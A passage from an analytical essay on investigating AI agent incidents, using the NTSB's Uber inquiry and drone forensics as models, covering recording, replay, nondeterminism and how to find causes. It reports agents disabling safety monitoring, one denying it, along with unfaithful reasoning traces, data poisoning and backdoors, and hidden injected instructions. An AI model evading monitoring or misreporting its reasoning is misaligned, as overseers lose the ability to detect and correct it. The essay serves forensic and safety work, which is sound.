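This list would work well for investigating the missing drawings, but it would have left out most of what mattered in the Uber case. It doesn't cover who was supervising the system, whether the deployer enforced its own rules, or whether somebody had removed a second check to save money. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has separate levels for organisational influence and unsafe supervision, but their own three groups have no clear place for either. A version for AI should restore both levels. For example, OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in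 went to an inbox for tips from the public, and an investigator couldn't learn why from a reasoning trace.

### Recorders

Accident investigators get much of their evidence from devices installed in case of an accident. Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. In the Tempe crash, the Volvo's own modules saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data. The NTSB used this data to check the speeds in Uber's data, but the modules didn't record how Uber's software had labelled the woman. That information survived because Uber was developing the software and recorded the whole trip.

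Automated cars need a further record, because investigators have to know whether the person or the system was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in lane, requires them to store the times when the system switches on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) goes further and proposes that every robot and autonomous system continuously record what its sensors detect and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators can find out why it caused an accident.

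Continuous recording suits agents better than recording triggered by a crash. The Volvo's restraint system treats a loss of 7 mph within a second as a sudden deceleration. The impact in Tempe slowed the car only from 39 mph to 37 in the first 0.7 seconds and didn't set off the airbags, so a recorder triggered by sudden deceleration could have failed to record a fatal crash. An agent that deletes the wrong folder produces no comparable signal. Its log looks the same as if it had deleted the right one, and it may be weeks before anyone notices the mistake.

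The drawback is that an agent's recorder would also store people's private conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited time by default, and longer if an incident comes to light or the agent does risky work, such as helping with financial decisions.

It also matters who extracts the recorded data. The NTSB reads flight recorders in its own laboratory, which handled 529 recording devices in fiscal year 2025, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how, in Tempe, Uber gave investigators a summary of the relevant data and then, at their request, a playback of the sensor recordings. An AI provider would probably do the same.

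### Whether a safety board could work for AI

Ezell and colleagues want governments to set up secure channels for reporting incidents, build the expertise to investigate causes, and require companies to keep and share the important data. They don't call for an AI equivalent of the NTSB, but such a board would be one way to do this, and it would need a firm basis in law. The United States had a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major intrusions but couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

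OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing billions of runs, and a board for AI could examine only a tiny fraction of what might go wrong on that scale. But the NTSB doesn't investigate every road accident either. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* explains that the NTSB also sorts accidents into classes by how deeply it will investigate them. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and the NTSB used the company's records of them as background. A board for AI could be just as selective, and one good investigation might help thousands of deployers, because they may all be using the same model. The hard part would be choosing which incidents to investigate. Public databases of AI incidents depend on news stories and voluntary submissions, so a board that relied on them would miss incidents that attract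 little attention.

Critics could also object that investigators have nothing to measure an AI company against. Investigators can check whether an airline followed detailed rules, but there is no agreed standard for how much freedom an AI agent should have to delete files. However, self-driving cars had no federal safety standards in 2018 either. The NTSB compared Uber's conduct with its own policies and with general principles of safety management, such as assessing risks in advance and checking that precautions work. That was enough to criticise Uber for banning its test drivers from using phones but rarely checking whether they complied. This approach would be less useful for investigating a company that carefully followed flawed policies.

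The NTSB's dependence on the companies it investigates is a more serious problem. The group that examined Uber's operations had only two members, the NTSB's own investigator and Uber's head of system safety. Uber also ran the simulation that showed its improved software would have braked in time. The Board argues that the parties stay out of the analysis and that it can compare sources. It did compare Uber's speed data with Volvo's, but it had no second source for the labels. RAND, too, recommended strengthening the party process.

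The party system also lets companies with competing interests check each other's claims, which may be the feature most worth copying. Volvo's representative sat in the same group as Uber's when investigators examined the driving software, and Volvo had a strong incentive to show that its own brakes would have worked. An AI board could likewise put the provider and the deployer in the same group. If the provider blamed the deployer's retrieval store, the deployer would have the knowledge and the motive to object. This works only if the provider brings the evidence, and Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that, without regulation, their proposals would depend on companies choosing to cooperate.

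People who have lost money or a relative may want compensation or a conviction, and a report on contributing causes provides neither. Supporters of accident investigation usually reply that other institutions can provide these while working alongside a safety board. In Tempe, police and safety investigators shared evidence, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Claimants may also benefit from the factual reports, which are public and often more detailed than anything a private lawyer could obtain.

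The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* states that the police or the FBI take over if an event turns out to be a crime. That division of labour is harder to maintain with AI. Investigators can often tell early whether somebody caused a plane crash deliberately. With an AI agent, the same wrong payment could come from a vague instruction, a software fault or a criminal's hidden text in an email, and finding out which may take most of the investigation. An AI safety board would therefore have to hash its copies and keep custody records from the first day, as if every case might end in court.

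## Can the event be preserved and replayed?

People who think the drone procedure carries over to AI systems can point out that drone examiners do not re-enact the crash. The examiner in the towpath case reads the flight log, and anyone who reads the same log in ten years will find the same positions and stick movements. An examiner can reread an agent's transcript in the same way. Dehghantanha and Homayoun are concerned with replaying the event, because an AI system given exactly the inputs it had on the day may do something different.

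Both sides are right, because one means playback, going through the recorded events again, and the other means replay, running the system again on the recorded inputs to see whether the behaviour recurs. The police principle that an independent party should be able to repeat the work and get the same result applies to the examiner's work, not the incident, so playback is enough. Investigators need replay for questions the record can't answer, such as whether the act was a fluke or something the system does one time in ten.

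### Playing back the record

An agent's run can be replayed if somebody planned for it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that saves every response from the model and the tools, and files each model response under a hash of the request that produced it. During playback, the agent's software makes the same requests and receives the saved responses instead of calling the model. In a strict mode, playback fails if the software depends on anything outside the log, such as the current time, and the error identifies the event responsible.

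*Repair or Resample* (2026) sets out the conditions for exact replay. The task, code and settings must be the same, and the agent's own software must always react to the same input in the same way, though the model itself can be unpredictable. The recording must include every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. During replay, the software must check that each new request matches the recorded one before it returns the saved response.

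An ordinary agent only partly meets the conditions for preserving and replaying an event. Gruber and Hilgert found that an examiner can rebuild earlier versions of OpenClaw's memory files from its transcripts, which record what the agent read and wrote. But the transcripts don't include edits the user made directly to the files.

### Why the same input can give a different output

Replay can fail for several reasons, and better recording cures only some of them.

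Random sampling is a deliberate part of how a model generates text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software normally picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them, and at temperature zero the software should always pick the likeliest. The random picks come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so an investigator who has the temperature and the seed can in principle repeat them.

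Customers are losing control over model settings such as temperature. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two services. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of zero, and another four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Logs can also record the wrong temperature. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that its experiment's logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the software had never sent them a temperature.

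**Numerical differences** remain even at temperature zero, because computers round. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. On a model's server, the order of additions depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which the customer can't see. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token builds on that choice.

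In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a simple test of replay. The researchers asked an open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

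*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities varied across several types of chip. The variation was significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible for those close to 0 or 1. A replay is therefore most likely to differ from the original event where the model's choice was close. An agent that was almost certain to delete a folder will probably delete it again, but one that was about equally likely to ask first may not.

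Better recording would hardly help here, because a provider would have to log how its servers grouped everyone's requests at each moment and then recreate the same load. The practical fix is to change how the server does the arithmetic.

**Changed retrieval stores and memory** are much easier to handle. If the deployer saves the context window for each response, later edits to the store don't affect the replay. A copy of the store alone is less dependable. Suzuki used Elasticsearch, a common search program, to build an index twice from identical data, and 3 of 33 searches gave different results. In another test, adding a document and then deleting it changed how the program ranked the others, because it had kept the deleted document internally. An attacker who planted a document and then removed it might therefore leave a store that looks untouched but behaves differently.

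**Hidden routing** means the customer doesn't know which machine, or sometimes which model, handled a request. Suzuki sent identical requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's service and through Amazon's. The output varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic and on two through Amazon. Oswald, Pérignon and colleagues also count routing inside the model as a cause of variation, since some models use only a few of their sub-networks, called experts, for each token. An investigator with a complete log of the routing outside the model would know which machine and model to test, but only the company running the service can keep that log.

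**Silent updates and retirement** change or remove the system itself. Anthropic tells developers that the weights behind a model's name stay fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling software around it can change, which occasionally alters the model's behaviour slightly. An accurate model name in a log therefore doesn't fully identify the system. Suzuki may have seen such a change with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On each of two days, the model gave the same verdict on each prompt in all five runs, but its verdict on one or two of the 70 prompts changed between the first day and the second.

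Outsiders can watch for changes to a model, though not easily. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes monitoring the token probabilities a service returns. Over two weeks, the probabilities GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" kept fluctuating, so a monitor has to distinguish an update from ordinary noise. Even a perfect record of updates wouldn't give investigators access to the old version.

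### How often replays differ

Experiments on whether models repeat their output give very different results depending on what they count as the same output. *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a preprint from March 2026, describes 4,104 experiments at temperature zero with fixed seeds. Models on providers' servers produced exact repeats of their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on local machines. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 120 exercise plans at temperature zero, 20 for each of six cases, and no two were identical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 different plans, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33.

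These figures make replay look worse than it is, because most investigators want to know whether the harmful act recurs and don't care about small changes in punctuation. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* found that the differing outputs meant nearly the same thing.

Suzuki's experiment comes closer to that. The models had to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, and to quote their evidence. Each of the 14 combinations of model and service received the same 70 prompts five times a day for two days. None gave identical output throughout, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Within a single day, the number of prompts with a changed verdict ranged from none to 18. The quoted evidence was less stable than the verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's service, changed its verdict on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. On one prompt, it decided once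 that the requirement was met, once that it wasn't, and three times that it couldn't tell.

Agents have more opportunities to diverge because each tool result affects the next step. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented financial cases. In the cases with usable records, about 94% to 95% of runs reached the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path, counting every tool call with its inputs and results. With three runs per case, the lowest possible figure is 33%. In one case, Sonnet referred the problem to a human all three times. In two runs it found a record of 50 similar cases, but in the third it worded its search differently and found nothing. A replay that ends in the same action is therefore weak evidence that the original run got there in the same way.

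### What repeatable inference costs

Engineers can remove the numerical differences by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it is handling. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. According to *Vosti* (2026), the AI company DeepSeek and two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since introduced similar modes.

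How much the method slows a system depends heavily on the model and the workload. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a small model, a job that normally took 26 seconds ran for 55, or 42 after some improvement. In Suzuki's test, the job took 18% longer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that the method cut the output of servers running large models by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing repeatable output can slow every other request in its batch, which in one test cut the server's speed by 56%.

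Both papers offer more efficient methods. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. Their servers produced 15% to 324% more output than with the fixed order of additions, though the method is best suited to busy servers and doesn't guarantee the same output on different hardware. *LLM-42* proposes checking only the requests that need to be repeatable. A bank might accept the extra processing for requests that move money and skip it for the rest.

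A provider that switches to repeatable arithmetic only after an incident may mislead the investigator. Suppose "New York City" had been the harmful output. A laboratory that later ran the same model in a repeatable mode would get the same answer every time. If that answer was "Queens", rerunning the model would never produce the harmful output, and the laboratory might wrongly conclude that somebody had forged the transcript.

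### How many replays are enough

When a model is served in the ordinary way, its output can vary between runs, so each replay is a sample. The investigator needs to know how many to run. If the act occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

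| Chance of the act in each run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

The same formula applies when the act doesn't recur at all. After 300 runs without it, an investigator can say with 95% confidence only that it happens in less than about 1% of runs. Suzuki applies the formula to the study's own results and finds that five identical runs rule out only a chance of change above 45%.

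For a widely used system, a limit of 1% is hardly reassuring. If an agent handles a million tasks a day, an act with a one-in-a-million chance per task will happen about once a day, but an investigator running 3,000 replays would have only a 0.3% chance of seeing it. Failing to reproduce an incident is therefore a poor reason to disbelieve the person who reported it. Running more replays is cheap when the system only answers questions. Suzuki made at least 9,800 calls to commercial models for about $1,291. Replaying an agent that works for an hour on each task would cost much more.

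The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions are the same as on the day of the incident, but either assumption may not hold. Gemini's verdicts were the same within each day but sometimes differed between days, so an investigator may learn little more from a hundred runs in one afternoon than from five. If the server is in repeatable mode, 300 identical runs should be counted as a single run.

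Conditions are harder to preserve for an agent than for a chatbot. In the case of the missing drawings, the agent deleted the folder because the disk was almost full. That freed space, so the examiner would have to restore a copy of the server from before the deletion and replay the request on that copy, where the agent can't delete anything that matters. If the agent also used outside services, the examiner can give it their recorded results. But Khatchadourian warns that a fixed list of results isn't enough if the agent sends a different query during the replay, and that the examiner needs a rule for such cases.

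The examiner must also decide where to start the replay. Replaying from the partner's message at 09:12 tests how often such a request leads to a deletion. If the replay starts just before the command, the agent has already chosen which folder to remove, so the test measures only how often it goes on to delete it, and the rate will probably be much higher. A rate reported without its starting point is hard to interpret. The rate from the partner's message may be more useful to a safety board, since the practice could measure it again after adding a confirmation step.

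### Gaps in the record

Playback and replay both depend on a complete record, but entries can go missing without anybody noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of the services behind its developer platform into several smaller ones and forgot a setting that one of them needed to publish audit logs. These logs record administrative actions, such as creating an access key, adding a user or changing a project. The affected entries went missing for about three months. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of entries. It learned of the problem when a customer reported it, and fixed it on 19 February 2026, within two and a half hours of opening an incident.

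OpenAI could only partly restore the missing entries. It had no other record of who performed each action or from which internet address, so those details are permanently lost. For some types of change, it could recover only the latest one. If somebody had created an access key in January and used it to run a malicious agent, the restored log might show that the key was created, but not who created it.

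Replay wouldn't have revealed a gap like this. As part of *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The repeated records still agreed perfectly, because the same calls were missing from all of them, and the files passed a format check. Checking for tools that the task required caught half of the altered records. Comparing the records with a separate list of calls, kept by the software that carried them out, caught all of the altered ones.

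Drone investigators already deal with deleted and contradictory logs. A flight log recorded during GPS spoofing also gives the same wrong result every time it is read. For both drones and AI systems, the remedy is to keep a second record that doesn't depend on the first. OpenAI advised its customers to consult their own identity and change records for the missing months. The main difference is scale, because one wrong setting at an AI provider can damage the evidence for many customers at once.

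### Signed versions and archived models

An AI system can preserve a record of an incident almost as well as a drone can if the deployer saves the context windows and tool results. It compares less well when an investigator wants to test the system itself, because the provider may have replaced the model.

Model version attestation would identify the right version, but somebody would also have to archive it. Suzuki recommends storing the weights, the surrounding software and the chip drivers, and has shown that such a system can be repeatable from end to end. The system tested read 337 documents and made 776 assessments. Every stage gave identical results after interruptions, on a later day and on another machine with the same type of chip, but 34 assessments changed on a different type of chip. Suzuki works for the company that sells this system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced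 the results.

Even a good archive can become harder to replay over time. EU rules require makers of medical devices to keep their technical documents for at least ten years, or 15 for implants. But providers retire hosted models at a few months' notice, and the right type of chip may be hard to find after a decade. Suzuki's fallback is to run the old cases on new hardware and list which results have changed. This would at least show an investigator how far to trust a replay on that hardware.

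An investigator could reproduce a model's response exactly, which nobody can do with a drone crash, if they had a signed version, the archived model and the saved context window, and if the model's arithmetic was already repeatable at the time of the incident. If the arithmetic wasn't repeatable, the investigator could use the same archive only to estimate how often the act occurs. A deployer could arrange all of this itself for an open model on its own machines, but would need the provider's help for a hosted one. Neither company can archive the websites, inboxes and bank systems that an agent dealt with, so the investigator will always depend on what somebody recorded of them at the time.

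## Can the records show why the system acted?

If the architects' agent deleted the harbour folder in every replay, the deletion clearly wasn't a fluke, but the practice would still want to know why it happened. An investigator can break that question into parts:

- **What did the system do?** The agent ran a command at 09:14 that deleted the drawings.
- **What set it off?** It could have been the partner's message, a hidden instruction in an email or a note in the agent's memory.
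- **Why did the model respond as it did?** The partner asked it to clear out anything the practice no longer needed. Another model might have asked first.

Investigators can often establish from logs what the system did. They can sometimes establish what triggered the action, if somebody saved the context window and only one thing in it could have been the trigger. They can seldom establish why the model responded that way, because its response depends on its weights, and nobody can work out the model's rules by reading them.

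An engineer can learn much more about the cause from a drone's log. Suppose it shows one of four motors slowing to a stop, the aircraft tipping towards that corner, and an impact two seconds later. The engineer can work out that an ordinary quadcopter can't stay level on three motors, then open the failed motor and look for the broken part. In the towpath case, the log linked the drift to the loss of satellite signal, because a drone can't correct for the wind without position data. The log didn't show why the signal failed.

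AI records often have the opposite gap. They may contain the exact text that triggered the agent's command, but the only evidence of that link may be that the text came first.

### Causes that look alike

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the advisory firm includes the main causes an investigator has to tell apart: poisoned training data, injected instructions, a corrupted retrieval store, a model change, a faulty tool permission, or no attack at all. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which causes harmful behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger.

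The advisory firm's clients would have seen the same bad advice whichever of these causes was responsible. An investigator with enough access could tell any two of them apart with the following tests.

| Test | Result that points to a cause | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspicious text from the saved context window and run the model again | The behaviour stops: injected instructions or a corrupted retrieval store | Look at the model and the permissions |
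| Find out how that text reached the model | From the firm's own document collection: a corrupted store. From an email, web page or tool result: injected instructions | The route remains unknown |
| Run the same context window on the previous version | The behaviour stops: a model change | The behaviour is older than the update |
| Search the training data for planted examples, and retrain without them if possible | The behaviour stops: poisoning | An innocent model change or no attack is more likely |
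| Compare the agent's permissions with what its job required | It could do more than it needed to: a faulty permission | The permissions were reasonable, so look at why the model misused them |

Causes can also combine. Poisoned examples may reach customers through a model update, and a planted document may contain hidden instructions as well as false facts. An investigator who finds a faulty permission should keep looking, because it explains why nothing stopped the action but not why the model attempted it.

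The hardest two explanations to tell apart are probably poisoning and no attack. An investigator concludes that there was no attack by ruling out the alternatives, and a search that finds no planted examples may have missed them. An odd training choice is also weak evidence that anyone meant to cause harm because, as Staeves and colleagues point out, developers still largely try different configurations and keep the most successful one.

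### Did the AI system do it?

In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) proposed that investigators ask whether the AI system caused the incident and, if so, why. They were mainly interested in systems that someone had deliberately made malicious. For example, a criminal buys a delivery drone, changes its objective so that it drops its parcel on a person, and then restores the original objective, so police who seize the drone find that it delivers parcels normally.

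They tested part of this idea with small image-recognition networks of the kind that might steer such a drone. One class of image represented a landing pad and was the signal to drop the parcel. They trained 30 networks normally, 30 with images of the attacker's target in place of the landing-pad images, and 30 with both kinds of image.

All the networks misclassified about 44% of ordinary images, so their overall error rates did not distinguish them. The replaced images were easy to detect because the error rate for landing pads rose from 40% to 99%. When the attacker kept the landing pads and added the target, that error rate was 42%, which looks normal.

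To detect the added images, Schneider and Breitinger showed the networks new pictures and looked for ones that tended to trigger the drop. They then checked which internal features those pictures activated. Pictures resembling the target tended to trigger the drop but shared almost no features with ordinary landing pads.

This is encouraging, but the investigator needs the right pictures to test, and a language model has far more possible triggers than a parcel drone. The networks were also inaccurate, and Schneider and Breitinger did not resolve how to detect that somebody had reset a system.

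They also ask how likely the suspect system is to make these decisions compared with other models, which is useful to know well beyond cases of tampering. If several unrelated models also delete the harbour folder when they get the same context window, tampering with this one becomes a less likely explanation. If only this model deletes it, the provider has more reason to examine how that model was trained.

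### Changing the input to find the trigger

An investigator who can still run the model can test a suspected trigger by editing it in the prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this method with a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, picks out unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to see which edits make the behaviour more or less common. An investigation typically costs one or two dollars.

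In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which was misleading given how the code used them. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call. Its system prompt included the instruction to reply with "NO other text", and without that instruction the model pointed out that the file was missing. An investigator who searched the logs only for malicious text would have missed both triggers.

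The same method could help with the missing drawings if the agent had also read an email containing a hidden instruction. Suppose it deletes the folder in 80% of replays with the email and in 20% without it. Then at least three-quarters of the deletions with the email present depended on it, since (80 − 20) / 80 = 0.75. The examiner can't be certain that the real deletion was one of those, but the replays are much better evidence than the order of the messages.

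The examiner has to choose the edits carefully. If the email and the partner's message would each have been enough to cause the action, removing only one changes nothing, so the examiner must also try removing both. Deleting a whole email may remove harmless facts along with the hidden instruction, so it is better to replace only the instruction. Karvonen and colleagues also found behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason after minor rewording, such as a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna.

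These experiments identify what set off the behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues claim no more than that. Renaming the inputs showed that Gemma relied too heavily on their names, but it didn't show what in the model's training caused this.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A model's reasoning trace is the obvious place to look for its reasons. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer. They often test this by adding a hint, such as the user's guess, to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

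In a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 openly released models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency, and 53.9% of those that appealed to the user's opinion.

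A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an investigator who has the answer without the trace may miss most of them. Young also warns that the results depend on how researchers classify the cases. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a court shouldn't treat any one of these figures as the error rate of reasoning traces.

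Hints in exam questions aren't much like emails that an agent reads during a task. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation. They asked 15 openly released models for a view on 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included clues to the user's own preference. The clue was either in the user's message or in data returned by a tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or a browser history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The full set had 5,100 samples.

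Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how it arrived. Among those answers, every model's trace was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Traces also recorded such decisions less often with raw material than with a plain summary.

Gema and colleagues then told the models to explain how each source had shaped their answers. This reduced the difference between tools and user messages in seven models, but increased it in four. In some of the seven, the difference shrank mainly because the traces disclosed less about clues in the user's message.

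That makes agents harder to investigate, since hidden instructions usually arrive through tools. But the experiment was about preferences, and a model might be more likely to comment on an instruction to delete files. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A trace can also make a bad decision look responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to follow a source but sometimes substituted their own judgement. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces on such sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without saying so in the trace. A reader who hasn't seen the original instruction might find Claude's reasoning sensible, so investigators should read the trace and the instruction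 together.

Reasoning traces are therefore more useful for what they contain than for what they leave out. If the agent's trace cites the hidden instruction in the email, the examiner has a strong lead to test, but a trace that doesn't mention the email is only weak evidence that the email had no influence.

The examiner often won't have the full trace anyway. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw can save only what the provider sends it. The providers of Claude and Gemini return a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that the examiner can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and useful. But summarizing is another step at which information may be lost, and the examiner can't check the summary against the original.

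### Asking the agent

An agent's own explanation of why it acted may be unreliable. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents doing routine coding tasks had disabled safety monitoring and that one had denied it. The reason is still unknown, according to *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026).

An agent's account may be wrong even if nothing in its training encourages it to mislead. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. A different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. They found no evidence that a model had special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

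They also trained models to explain themselves at greater length. On new cases, these explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An investigator should treat an agent's explanation as a suggestion for the next experiment.

### Looking inside the model

Someone with the weights and training data can try to find out why the model responds as it does. The advisory firm's provider relied on **training-data attribution**, which tries to identify the training examples that influenced an output. Retraining the model without the suspected examples would test their influence directly, but this is usually too expensive for a large model. Many attribution methods instead compare the change a training example would make to the weights with the change that would make the harmful output more likely.

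The provider can use these estimates to decide where to look. If the suspicious examples are in a small fine-tuning set, the provider may be able to test their effect directly by repeating the fine-tuning without them and checking whether the assistant still recommends the fraudulent product. Even if the recommendation disappears, the test wouldn't identify who planted the examples.

Comparing weights is most useful for ruling out a cause. If the weights from before and after the trouble began have the same hash, the provider didn't change the model, though it may have changed the surrounding software. If the hashes differ, the investigator learns only that something changed, as it does in every ordinary update. Comparing how the two versions behave on the same inputs is usually more informative than comparing their weights directly.

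**Interpretability** tools are meant to turn a model's internal activity into something people can understand. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of them. One answers questions about the activity, another describes it in ordinary language, and the third breaks it down into labelled features. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Claude could consult a tool up to five times.

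None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, including when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the ordinary-language tool's output included a causal link only 0.6% of the time.

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors examine models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because such narrow training leaves traces that stand out as unrelated to the current prompt. If so, interpretability may be better at detecting a crudely poisoned model than at explaining why an ordinary one misread an instruction. The experiment didn't allow the tools to alter the model's internal activity, though doing so might have revealed more.

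For now, none of these methods is enough on its own to establish a cause. A provider's case would be much stronger if attribution identified certain training examples, the behaviour first appeared in the version trained on them, and it disappeared when the provider removed them.

### Probable causes without complete mechanisms

Supporters of accident investigation can fairly reply that safety boards don't wait for a complete explanation of the mechanism either. In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the death without having to explain what was going on in her brain. It relied on the video, the streaming records and existing research on people who supervise reliable machines.

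Investigators could treat a model in much the same way. They might find that the hidden instruction made the deletion four times as likely, that the model often follows such instructions, and that the agent could delete a client's folder without confirmation. Those findings would support a statement of probable cause, even if nobody could explain how the model's weights led it to treat the email as a command. The evidence would be better than in Tempe in one respect, because investigators could rerun the model 30 times with the instruction and 30 times without it, while the NTSB couldn't repeat the operator's drive with and without the television programme.

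How well this reply works depends on what people want to do with the finding. The architects can add a confirmation step without knowing what set off the deletion, and it would protect them against several of the possible causes. The advisory firm has a harder decision. Cleaning the retrieval store won't remove a fault in the fine-tuning data, and if the fault is in the store, a retrained model may give the same advice.

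Even if the experiments show that the email made the deletion much more likely, a prosecutor who wants to charge the sender needs more evidence, because the agent might have deleted the folder that morning anyway.

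## Who holds the evidence, and what stops them sharing it

Suppose the prosecutor pursues the sender anyway. The architects can hand over the email and the agent's transcript. But an email company has the sender's account details, and the model's provider has the full reasoning trace, while the architects may have only a summary of it. Neither company has done anything wrong, yet each has reasons to refuse or to share as little as possible.

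Drone investigators also deal with companies that are reluctant to share evidence, but by then they usually have the aircraft. Police with a warrant can seize a drone from an unwilling pilot. Someone investigating an AI incident may need several organisations to cooperate before there is anything to examine.

### What each party has, and what it could lose

| Party | Evidence it has | What it could lose by sharing |
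|---|---|---|
| Drone manufacturer | Cloud copies of flights; knowledge of the log formats | Customers' goodwill, or a lawsuit if the drone was faulty |
| Pilot | Aircraft, controller, phone and cloud account | A criminal case or a claim for damages |
| Aviation authority | The name behind a registration number | Very little |
| Police | Whatever they have seized | A prosecution, if the defence finds a flaw in it |
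| AI provider | Weights, training records and its own server logs | Trade secrets, users' trust and possibly a lawsuit |
| Deployer | System prompt, retrieval store, permissions and its own logs | Its clients' confidence, or a negligence claim |
| User | Messages, replies and the visible effects | Privacy, and perhaps an argument about who was to blame |
| Cloud host | Disk snapshots and network records of rented machines | Its other customers' trust |
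| Affected outsider | The damaged system and its logs | Its reputation, if its security was weak |
| AI regulator | Companies' earlier reports | Companies' willingness to confide in it |

In most drone cases, the pilot has the most to lose, and the pilot's devices are also the easiest to seize. The manufacturer is often a bystander. An AI provider holds nearly all the evidence about the model and may also be responsible for the harm, so the investigator has to ask a possible culprit for the best evidence. This may explain why drone and AI investigations go differently, though what each party stands to lose is inferred from its position, not from a count of refusals.

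The deployer's interests can help an investigator when they conflict with the provider's. If a bank's assistant sends money to the wrong account, the bank would rather blame the model, and the provider would rather blame the permissions the bank gave the assistant. Each therefore has a motive to release records that incriminate the other, and an investigator who asks both for their records of the same request may learn more than either meant to reveal. The cloud host is the closest to a neutral source. If an architecture firm's drawings disappear from a rented server, the host has no stake in the cause and may have a snapshot of the disk from the night before.

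An outsider affected by an incident is in the weakest position to get evidence. A bank can insist on access to logs in its contract with the provider, but the owner of a website that someone else's agent breaks into has no contract with anyone involved.

### DJI's formats and a provider's weights

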